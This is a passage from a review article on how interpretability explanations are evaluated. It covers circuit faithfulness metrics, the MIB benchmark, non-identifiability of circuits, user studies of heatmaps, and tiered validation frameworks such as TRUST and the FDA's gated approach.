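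Score changes are harder to interpret when the text collection changes, since a feature for computer code may correctly get a low score on Wikipedia. But scores also changed between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is much less plausible.

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that these choices matter more than the design of the SAE, which accounted for less than 7% of the variation in simulation scores on Pythia. This is a serious problem for anyone who picks the "most interpretable" features for closer study. It affects comparisons of average scores less, because much of the noise cancels out over hundreds of features. Chanin found that the average score for automated interpretation varied by only about 0.004 between runs. Averages are still hard to compare across papers that use different texts. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71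 depending on the collection of texts.

### What a pass leaves open

A method can pass the weight-randomisation test and still be completely wrong. If a method passes because its rankings change when the weights become random, then reversing all its rankings produces another method that passes, since the Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after randomisation stays the same. If the original method correctly ranked the metal token on an X-ray first, the reversed method ranks it last.

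Comparisons with random networks have a similar limit. If a probe does better on a trained network than on a random one, training has made some information easier to read from the network's activity, but the network may not use that information. An SAE that clearly beats its frozen versions has gained something from training, but its entries may still not be the units the model works with.

Consistency doesn't show that the scores are accurate either. Van der Ben and colleagues say they tested whether the scores are consistent, not whether they capture interpretability, and Chanin points out that an arbitrary but repeatable calculation would also give consistent scores.

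*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that beating a random network is a low bar and that non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence equally well, is a deeper problem. Its simplest example is like the toy pneumonia score, but with two internal units, either of which is enough to produce the output. An explanation that keeps only one unit reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly, whichever unit it keeps. Beating a random network therefore gives no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

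## How are accounts of a model's internal mechanisms tested?

If a circuit carries out a behaviour, the rest of the model should hardly matter for it. Researchers test this by switching off everything outside the circuit and checking whether the behaviour remains. The most studied behaviour is indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a circuit for IOI in GPT-2 Small made up of 26 attention heads, which are components that move information from one word's position to another's.

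### From a behaviour to a score

A typical circuit study has five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour and a number that measures it. For IOI, this is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".
2. Pair each prompt with a counterfactual prompt, for example one where the two names swap roles.
3. Score every connection by how much the logit difference changes when activity from the counterfactual prompt replaces the activity passing along it.
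4. Keep the highest-scoring connections as the circuit.
5. Ablate everything outside the circuit, run the prompts again and compare the result with the full model's.

Measuring every effect exactly in step 3 requires a separate run for each connection, which is too slow for large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together by multiplying gradients by changes in activity, much as Gradient×Input does for pixels. EAP-IG averages the gradients over several steps, like Integrated Gradients. ACDC tests connections by patching and removes those that have little effect, while mask-based methods train a switch for each connection.

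*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists three criteria for judging the result:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit alone performs about as well as the full model.
- **Completeness:** the circuit includes everything the model uses for the behaviour. To test this, researchers remove the same components from the circuit and from the full model, and check that the two still behave alike.
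- **Minimality:** every part of the circuit is necessary.

The full GPT-2 Small had an average logit difference of 3.56 on IOI, and the circuit's differed from it by 0.46, or 13%. More recent work often uses a ratio instead:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(model) − m(nothing)]

Here m is the logit difference and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. If the model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the fully ablated model −1, faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8.

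The IOI researchers added the other two criteria because other heads took over when they knocked out the heads that copy the right name to the output. A circuit without these "backup heads", as they called them, could therefore be faithful and still leave out part of the mechanism.

Suppose a model outputs the larger of two internal signals, a and b. Both signals always have the same positive value, and ablating a signal sets it to zero.

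| Circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a alone | yes | no: without a, the circuit outputs 0 but the model's output is unchanged | yes |
| b alone | yes | no, for the same reason | yes |
| a and b | yes | yes | only if the tester may remove one signal before testing the other |

As with the two signs in the toy pneumonia score, removing either signal alone from the full model changes nothing.

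*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out that the formulas can also fail to capture the verbal definitions. The 13% figure, for instance, compares averages. If a model's logit differences on two prompts are 2 and 4, and a circuit's are 4 and 2, both average 3, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt.

### Models with a built-in mechanism

Researchers can check a proposed circuit directly if they built the mechanism themselves. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, makes this possible by translating a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One such program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". In the compiled network, a component in the first layer marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0, and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks. For the input "x a x",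 the outputs are 1, 1/2 and 2/3.

Compiled weights are very different from trained ones, so a method might succeed on them and fail on ordinary networks. InterpBench addresses this by training a new transformer to use the same mechanism as the compiled one. Training replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another, and requires the output to change as the program's output would if the matching variable were replaced in the same way. It also penalises contributions from components outside the intended circuit. The resulting weights and activity resemble those of an ordinary network, but the mechanism is still known.

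To explain a mechanism, researchers must locate its components and work out what each one does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do the second step for 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits. The agents received each circuit with some examples of its inputs and outputs. They observed each component, proposed a role for it and tested the proposal by intervening. The best of the four language models used as agents sorted 79% of components correctly into five types, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common type. The best score for describing components in words was only 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents' first hypotheses usually fitted their observations, and most failures came later, from incomplete test plans, faulty code or unresolved questions.

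Khan and colleagues left out IOI because the agents might have remembered the published answer. Testing on built-in mechanisms avoids that problem, but the InterpBench programs mostly count, sort and match symbols. They serve as a positive control, and success on them doesn't show that a method works on what a large model learns from ordinary text.

### A benchmark for ordinary models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on four trained language models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The four main tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and ARC, which consists of school science questions. Researchers submit their results for scoring on a private test set, which makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

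The first of its two tracks is about finding circuits. A circuit's faithfulness depends on how many connections it keeps, so the benchmark tests each method at many sizes. With f(Cₖ) as the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections, the two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is high if the circuits do the task well. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is low if they behave like the model, including where the model does badly. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model with a built-in IOI circuit, so they could use the AUC to measure how well a method ranked the true connections above the others.

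| Method | CMD on IOI in GPT-2 (low is good) | AUC on the built-in circuit (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| EAP with average activity as the replacement | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.42 | 0.71 |
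| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Mueller and colleagues found that the version of EAP-IG that takes steps between inputs performed best on average across the models and tasks. Circuits made of connections also performed better than circuits made of whole components, because including a component brings in all its outgoing connections.

The last column is the only one where the right answer is known, and its results hardly agree with those in the other column. Exact patching had the best CMD on GPT-2 but did worse than random scores at finding the built-in circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave exact patching too few examples, and that the effect of removing each connection alone may not predict the effect of removing many at once. The two columns also come from different models, and one built-in circuit is a very small sample. Still, I wouldn't take a good CMD as evidence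 that a method finds the true mechanism.

CPR has no upper limit, which is a different weakness. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for EAP-IG on IOI in Gemma-2. These scores must come from different selections of connections, because if the faithfulness of a single series of circuits averages 3.20, its average distance from 1 is at least 2.20. A circuit can reach a faithfulness of 3 by leaving out the parts of the model that work against the right answer. Such a circuit may be useful for improving the model, but it is a poor description of what the model does.

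The second track starts from a hypothesis about the steps of a calculation and looks for the activity that represents one of those steps. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying the one. The sum 30 + 47 has a carry of zero, and putting that carry into 17 + 25 makes the hypothesised algorithm give 32 instead of 42. Researchers copy the activity that is supposed to represent the carry from the model's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25, and count a success if the model also answers 32.

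The best method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions in the model's activity that make such swaps succeed. On questions about which continent a city is in, it averaged 75% on Gemma-2, compared with 66% for a selection of individual neurons and 64% for sparse autoencoder features. DAS had an advantage because it trains on the quantity that the benchmark measures. On the carry in addition, every method was at chance on Gemma-2, and the best result on Llama was 65%, in its best layer. As with the missing SP1 sites in DNA, either the methods failed or the models don't use the feature being tested for, in this case a carry.

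Arad and colleagues later organised a competition in which four teams entered ten methods. The submissions raised the scores, but the organisers found no clear winner. Combining several methods' scores gave the strongest CPR, while discarding connections with inconsistent effects helped to give especially good CMD. On the second track, letting DAS learn nonlinear patterns raised its continent score on Llama from 75% to 83%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough nonlinear mapping can find almost any variable, even one that isn't in the model, so the gain may come from the mapping.

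The leaderboard is still open, and researchers still used the benchmark in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a method called RelP had the best CMD on three of five Llama tasks and the second best on the other two. *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) compares a new method with an earlier one on twelve combinations of model and task. The new method had the better average CMD (about 0.24, compared with about 0.92), but the earlier one had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the model's performance. The ranking of methods can therefore still depend on whether they are compared by CPR or CMD.

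### When the worse circuit gets the better score

A benchmark based on faithfulness relies on the assumption that better circuits score higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026). They were concerned that ablation changes the conditions in which a circuit works, because the components inside the circuit still run but receive replaced signals from outside it. A circuit might therefore score well because it works with the replaced signals, which never occur in the model's normal use.

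They used four tasks with published circuits and ten InterpBench tasks. Besides IOI, the published circuits covered Greater-Than (completing a year so that it is later than another), Docstring (completing the documentation of a Python function) and Acronym. For every circuit they calculated two numbers:

- **Faithfulness (F):** how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's on 100 validation prompts. They measured it under three kinds of ablation, which replace outside signals with activity from another prompt (resampling), with averages, or with zeros.
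- **Held-out behaviour (Q):** how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, always under resampling. For Greater-Than, Q is instead the share of answers that are valid later years.

Take two circuits of the same size, and call the one with the higher Q better. Faithfulness misranks the pair if

Q(better) > Q(worse), but F(worse) > F(better)

Comparing only circuits of equal size matters because a larger circuit would tend to preserve more behaviour anyway.

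In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues created circuits without a search method, by taking each reference circuit and replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of them with others. They then compared the resulting circuits with each other. Under resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the four published tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% on InterpBench. In the second experiment, they ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (a mask-based method) 30 times on each task and compared the circuits that each method produced. The table gives the share of pairs misranked on the published tasks and, in brackets, the average loss in Q from choosing the wrong circuit, in percentage points.

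| Circuits | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, edited by hand | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Found by EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Found by Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The headline range of 13.2% to 24.4% comes from the resampling column, where the losses are small. On most of these tasks, Q is calculated from 300 answers (100 prompts with three replacements each), so a loss of 1.1 points is about three answers. Many of these pairs were nearly tied, and another 100 prompts might have reversed the order of some. The mismatch also arises partly because F compares whole sets of probabilities, while Q compares only the final answer, which a tiny change can flip.

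The zero-ablation results are harder to dismiss. On Greater-Than, choosing the circuit with the higher faithfulness was slightly worse than choosing at random, and a wrong choice lost about a quarter of the model's behaviour. Switching to a different formula for faithfulness didn't help much. Geng and colleagues tried two others. Among the circuits that search methods had found for the published tasks, all three formulas gave the worse circuit a higher score in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, or 8.5%.

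They then tested whether the replaced signals were responsible for the misrankings. They selected 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts, with a gap of at least half a point in Q. For each pair, they put the full model's normal signals back into some of the ablated connections and checked whether the better circuit now scored higher. They tried up to 50 combinations of connections per pair and counted a pair as a success only if the same combination worked on both sets of prompts. This reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

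This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to the wrong rankings. But a search with 50 attempts has many chances to reverse a close ranking, and the main results don't show how often the same search would overturn a correct one. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a restored signal may give a circuit information it couldn't have computed on its own, so they present the procedure as a diagnostic rather than a better score.

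The larger limitation is that the study's yardstick, Q, measures behaviour, and a circuit can give the model's answers without containing the model's mechanism. Q is also measured under resampling, so it may have the same kind of distortion the study is about. This partly explains why the Greater-Than figure jumps from 4.4% when F uses resampling too to 53.4% when F uses zero ablation. The jump shows that the two ablation methods rank these circuits very differently, but not that resampling gives the correct ranking.

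Some evidence supports Q. The built-in InterpBench circuits matched their models on at least 97% of answers, and Q generally fell as the researchers replaced more of a reference circuit. But on Docstring, the published circuit matched only 34% of the model's answers, and three of the four search methods found circuits that did better on average. Even built-in circuits need some interpretation. One InterpBench circuit has 30 listed connections, but Geng and colleagues had to keep 587 to reproduce what its components do.

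### Counting rival explanations

If several circuits deserve the same score, a problem called non-identifiability, better scoring would not help. In the two-signal model, even a preference for simpler explanations gives no reason to choose a alone over b alone, because the two are symmetric. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows what would distinguish the explanations in a nearly identical example.

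Suppose both signals are 3 and a researcher forces a to 5. The model outputs 5. The explanation "only b matters" predicts 3, so it fails. Forcing b to 5 instead refutes "only a matters" in the same way. Only the explanation that includes both signals passes both tests. More tests of this kind can rule out further explanations, but they can't restore one that has already failed. The necessary tests are obvious in this example, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding them in a large network, where backup paths may operate only in some contexts, as an open problem.

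In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass testing in networks small enough to search completely. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They explained it in two ways.

The first approach was to find circuits and then interpret them. The researchers tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, which is often ambiguous. If a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are, then a cut-off at 0.5 makes it an OR gate and a cut-off at 1.5 makes it an AND gate. Even when they counted only readings that were consistent with the rest of the circuit, they found an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543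 in total.

The second way was to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR has many equivalent formulas, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms using swaps like those in the benchmark's second track. Both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first approach. No network had exactly one circuit explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one place for an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

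The totals overstate the number of different explanations. The search accepted any perfect circuit, minimal or not, so two circuits that differ by one idle connection count separately. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, which not everyone would. The result for the two algorithms doesn't depend on either choice. It is the most troubling result because swaps, the kind of test that settled the two-signal example, didn't single out an answer here.

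Nobody knows whether large language models have the same problem, because no one can list all their circuits. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were also tiny. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why it would.

### How two circuits come to look alike

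Researchers also compare circuits across models, for example to see whether further training has changed a mechanism. Sheng and Fu (July 2026) showed in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* how much such a comparison can depend on details that papers often leave out. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Some models were dense, and others were trained with a fixed share of their weights forced to zero.

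To compare a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero, Sheng and Fu listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit. The lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.666, or about eight of the ten heads in common. This overlap was weak evidence that the two models share a mechanism, because many heads were tied and the software broke ties in numerical order, so it tended to pick the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, without changing the circuits or the scores, the index fell to 0.028, or about half a head in common.

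Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an index of 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected from random choices weighted by score. The models may still work the same way, since two circuits can carry out the same steps with different components.

Sheng and Fu's ranking of models by the relative size of their circuits was more stable. The models had started reinforcement learning from three different earlier versions. Their ranking stayed the same when Sheng and Fu repeated the extraction of the smallest type of circuit. For two broader types, it stayed the same whether they represented two parts of each attention head together or separately. So a claim that one training recipe leads to smaller circuits can be reproducible even when one about which heads are involved is not.

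### One true mechanism, or one that works?

Some researchers think a network carries out one particular algorithm, and that an explanation is right only if it describes that algorithm. On this view, the 45,543 readings of the XOR network show that the tests failed, since at most a few can be true. Other researchers require only that people can use an explanation to predict and control what the model does. Physicists similarly accept both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the same motion in different terms and make identical predictions.

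The disagreement has already affected how researchers judge one method, DAS. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that interventions like those in DAS can work by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use, and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still predicts and controls the model's behaviour. According to Méloux and colleagues, the dispute eased once it was clear that the two sides wanted different things from an explanation.

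*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the practical view, but points out that people who believe in one true mechanism have even more reason to care about identifiability, because they need evidence that singles out that mechanism. I think the practical view is more workable for now, provided that "control" means more than reproducing the output. Suppose the two equal signals, a and b, make a model give dangerous advice, and an engineer trusts the faithful circuit that contains only a. The engineer removes a, but the advice continues because of b. The explanation predicted every normal output but did not enable the engineer to stop the advice.

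A practical claim therefore needs a test of the specific change someone wants to make. Sheng and Fu ran such a test on proofs that combine several rules. They took one of their sparse models and removed the components that were in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuits for the single rules. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed at 99.5% or more. Other circuits might pass the same test, but the result shows what to remove to impair that skill in that model, and roughly how well removing it would work.

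## What do tiered frameworks require, and do the tiers hold up?

Every check on an explanation misses some errors, so several groups of researchers have combined checks into frameworks and put them in order. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed an early one with three levels, which differ in how closely the test resembles real use:

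- **Functionally grounded:** no people take part. Researchers score explanations with a formula, such as the area under a deletion curve.
- **Human-grounded:** people, often without special training, do a simplified task. For example, they see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's output.
- **Application-grounded:** the intended users do the real job or part of it, as when doctors make diagnoses with and without heatmaps.

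A formula is inexpensive to use, but it is only a proxy for what users need. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend formulas mainly for types of explanation that have already worked in tests with people. They also accept formulas when a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical. They wanted the levels to inform each other, so that researchers could use results from real tasks to decide which formulas to trust.

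### Why formulas can't stand in for people

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether heatmaps help people predict a classifier's answers. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed about 240 for each of three tasks. Participants studied 15 images with the classifier's answers, and most of them also saw heatmaps. After every five images, they predicted the classifier's answers for seven new ones without heatmaps. The table shows the accuracy of participants who had studied heatmaps divided by the accuracy of those who had not, so 1 means no benefit.

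| Heatmap | Wolves and huskies | Two plant families, from leaves | Two fox species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Removing one patch | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient×Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control: striking areas, found without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

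The plain gradient was among the least useful methods for wolves and huskies but tied for first on leaves, and no method helped on foxes. Colin and colleagues also calculated a deletion score for each method, but it predicted usefulness poorly. On the first two tasks, some of the least useful methods had the best scores. The researchers suspect heatmaps fail on foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. A heatmap can mark a fox's ears without showing whether their shape, size or colour matters.

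This is good evidence against choosing heatmaps for people by their deletion scores, but weaker evidence about faithfulness itself, because the choice of fill-in can change which method wins a deletion test. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided that problem by controlling how correct the explanations were. They simulated an AI that sorted line charts into two classes by their local peaks and troughs, then highlighted a region that overlapped the deciding part of the chart by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each of 200 participants saw one level of overlap, practised on 20 charts with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

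| Overlap with the deciding part | Average accuracy | People who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People did clearly worse at 70% correctness than at 85%, but lowering correctness further to 55% made no meaningful difference. Raising a method's correctness from 55% to 70% would therefore improve its score without benefiting these users. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

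Even among the 51 people who saw perfect explanations, only 23 predicted at least 80% of the answers, and nine of those 23 described the wrong rule. People were also poor judges of their own understanding. At 55% overlap, average accuracy was close to guessing, but 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The exact thresholds may not apply to other tasks, since the study used one artificial task with four levels of correctness.

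Tests on professional tasks have given mixed results. Nguyen (2021) found in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* that heatmaps made people and AI together less accurate than the AI alone at identifying dog breeds. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that clinicians generally say they like heatmaps, but one of the more rigorous studies it covers found little benefit. In that study, the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions, and only to 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. When an explanation led them to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31% of the time.

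In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, an AI's predictions raised dermatologists' accuracy by about six percentage points, but explanations added no significant improvement. A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that explanations significantly raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists, from 79.9% to 82.7%, with 34 improving and 20 getting worse. A deletion score could not have predicted these mixed results.

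### Genomics guidelines and the rule to stop

Zhou and colleagues arranged the guidelines from their DNA study by effort, and they consider the low-effort ones mandatory.

| Effort | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Low | **G1:** apply at least three methods of different types and report how far they agree |
| Low | **G2:** compare the scores with random scores and with shuffled sequences |
| Low | **G3:** choose numerical criteria before looking at the explanations |
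| Low | **G4:** report results for all test cases, not a few examples |
| Moderate | **G5:** run faithfulness tests and compare them with random masking |
| Moderate | **G6:** test under varied conditions, such as confident and uncertain predictions |
| High | **G7:** run laboratory experiments on targets drawn from the whole range of scores, register the targets in advance and report every result |

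G7 is usefully stricter than common practice. Testing only the highest-scoring sites can reveal false positives but not false negatives, so G7 also calls for experiments on functional parts of DNA that the method scored low.

The guidelines form a workflow that starts with the low-effort checks. If the methods strongly disagree or do about as well as chance, researchers should stop, because the explanations are probably unreliable. Zhou and colleagues see the computational checks as a way to keep laboratories from wasting money on bad leads.

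Their own results for the protein CTCF are a good test of this rule. On NTv3, all five methods found the binding site far more often than chance, but their rankings agreed only weakly, as they did for the other proteins. So a researcher who judged agreement by rank correlation would probably have stopped work on CTCF.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose two methods both rank the 19 letters of a CTCF site above the other 493 letters, but order the letters within each group at random. If p is the site's share of the sequence, their expected rank correlation is about

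3p(1 − p) = 3 × 0.037 × 0.963 ≈ 0.11

Both methods find the site perfectly, but their correlation is close to zero. Their lists of the top 20 letters would share at least 19, for a Jaccard index of at least 0.90. The stop rule could work much better if it compared top-20 lists, but Zhou and colleagues don't say which measure to use or how much disagreement counts as strong.

Stopping when methods do no better than chance can also keep researchers from learning something important about the models. For SP1 and TBP, the methods probably missed the binding sites because the models weren't using them, and a researcher who stopped at the first stage wouldn't discover this. A needless stop still costs much less than a failed series of laboratory experiments, but a better rule would require researchers to find out why the methods disagree before they spend more money.

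The order of the guidelines is also questionable, because none of the mandatory checks tests whether the explanation is true of the model. A basic faithfulness test takes little computation, so it could be part of the minimum standard. Masking the 20 highest-scoring letters and comparing the effect with ten random choices, as G5 suggests, takes 11 extra runs of the model per sequence. In silico mutagenesis, which researchers might use to satisfy G1, takes 1,536 runs if it tries all three alternative letters at each of 512 positions.

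### TRUST and its grades

In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) order the five tiers of their TRUST framework by strength of evidence instead of effort. The framework is named after the tiers' initials.

| Tier | What it demands |
|---|---|
| 1. Task-aligned foundations | The model predicts well on several measures and for important subgroups. The explanation reflects the model's internal logic and helps particular people with a particular task. |
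| 2. Rigorous grounding | Independent experts review the explanations in a familiar format and with a realistic workload, preferably without knowing which ones are negative controls. |
| 3. Unifying understanding | Similar inputs get similar explanations, people from different professions read them the same way, and the examples represent the intended use. |
| 4. Scope transferability | The method works on dozens of varied tasks, some with known answers, and its limits are clear. |
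| 5. Targeted prospective validation | The explanation leads to a new experiment or intervention, and the outcome confirms it. |

They graded four methods:

- **iRF** (iterative random forest) trains many decision trees on biological data and looks for features that keep appearing together on a path through the trees, which it treats as a sign of an interaction.
- **CD-T** finds circuits in transformers. The case study is a model that reads pathology reports and grades prostate cancer.
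- **SPEX** masks words in different combinations to find the ones that matter jointly to a language model. The case study uses questions that need facts from several documents.
- **GCT** (generative causal testing) explains a model that predicts brain activity from language. A language model summarises the phrases with the strongest predicted effect on one brain area, then writes stories on that theme. Researchers scan people as they take in the stories to see whether the area responds.

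| Tier | iRF | CD-T | SPEX | GCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | robust | partial | partial | partial |
| 2. Grounding | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| 3. Understanding | robust | partial | unaddressed | partial |
| 4. Transferability | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| 5. Prospective validation | robust | unaddressed | unaddressed | robust |

Some of the criticism behind these grades is specific and useful. Urologists who reviewed CD-T's output could recognise relevant words in the pathology reports, but a circuit of attention heads describes the steps of a calculation rather than a clinical reason. The reference answer for SPEX was a flat list of words that people had marked as supporting facts. Such a list can't confirm that the method found the right combinations of words.

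The choice of methods is less convincing. Yu co-authored the papers that introduced all four, and Sanchez and Yu say that the development of iRF inspired the framework, so it was likely to rate iRF highly. The low grades for CD-T and SPEX show that they didn't simply favour Yu's work, but they graded no one else's methods. The paper also doesn't define the boundary between "partial" and "robust". On Tier 4, which calls for dozens of tasks, iRF gets "partial" for three biological applications and some simulations, and SPEX gets the same grade for a handful of datasets.

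iRF's "robust" grade for prospective validation rests on two results. In fruit flies, 80% of the 20 pairwise interactions that iRF prioritised matched experiments in the published literature. This is encouraging, but it isn't prospective, because nobody ran a new experiment to test a prediction. The same comparison also counts towards iRF's grade for expert grounding, so one piece of evidence supports two tiers.

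In the other result, which is prospective, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions that a variant of iRF had suggested in a study of a heart disease. With so few experiments, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 28% to over 99%. Sixteen successes in 20 new experiments would give the same 80% rate but a narrower interval, from about 56% to 94%.

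Sanchez and Yu also don't report how often low-ranked or randomly chosen candidates pass the same experiments. If half of all plausible candidates would pass, at least four of five picked at random would still pass 19% of the time. G7 addresses this problem by drawing targets from the whole range of scores.

### Are the tiers steps?

GCT reached the top tier with only partial grades on the other four, and iRF did so with two partial grades. A method can therefore reach the top tier without fully meeting the lower ones. The tiers also don't form a single scale of evidence, because prospective validation can test a different claim from the one in Tier 1.

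Sanchez and Yu marked GCT down on Tier 1 because the language model that writes the summary may oversimplify or invent something, so the summary may not describe the model of brain activity. Success on the top tier doesn't fix this. If the summary says that an area responds to food and the scans confirm it, the researchers have learned something true about the brain, but the model of brain activity might have made its predictions from some other pattern in the phrases.

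The reverse can happen on a chest X-ray, where a heatmap that marks the metal token may be faithful even though no medical experiment will show that metal tokens cause pneumonia. A marker swap on new images, like DeGrave and colleagues', would be the appropriate prospective test. Prospective validation is strong evidence because researchers commit to a prediction before they know the answer, but the experiment has to test what the explanation describes.

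### Frameworks for medical images and model internals

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose a framework with real gates. The four researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, and have clinicians in mind as the users. A method goes through four tests in a fixed order:

1. **Consistency:** small changes to the image, such as noise or a slight rotation, don't change the explanation much.
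2. **Plausibility:** the explanation matches what experts marked.
3. **Fidelity:** the explanation is faithful to the model.
4. **Usefulness:** the explanation helps medical professionals do their task better or faster.

Only methods that pass the first three go on to tests with medical professionals, whose time is expensive. Lago and colleagues demonstrated those three on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion in a known place. Ablation-CAM, which switches off parts of the network to see which matter, did better on plausibility and fidelity than Eigen-CAM, which summarises the network's main patterns of activity. Lago and colleagues didn't test usefulness or set pass marks, so users of the framework have to justify their own pass marks for each application.

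The plausibility test is the weak point. Lago and colleagues describe a flawed classifier that recognises sick patients from information printed in the background of the image. A faithful heatmap would mark the background and score badly on plausibility. They conclude that researchers should evaluate plausibility and fidelity independently, but under their gates a heatmap that fails the plausibility test never reaches the fidelity test. The framework would therefore discard a heatmap that hospital staff could have used to spot a dangerous model.

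The heatmap would still fail if the two tests were swapped. If a method has to pass every test, the order doesn't change which methods pass. It only changes how much work the testing takes and what the testers learn about the failures. If they tested fidelity first, they would at least know that the heatmap was accurate, so the fault had to lie with the classifier.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, don't rank their criteria at all. They list five dimensions side by side:

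- **Attribution faithfulness:** the scores match the measured effects of changing the components.
- **Completeness:** the explanation covers most of the behaviour.
- **Stability:** the findings survive a new random seed, different settings or a rephrased prompt.
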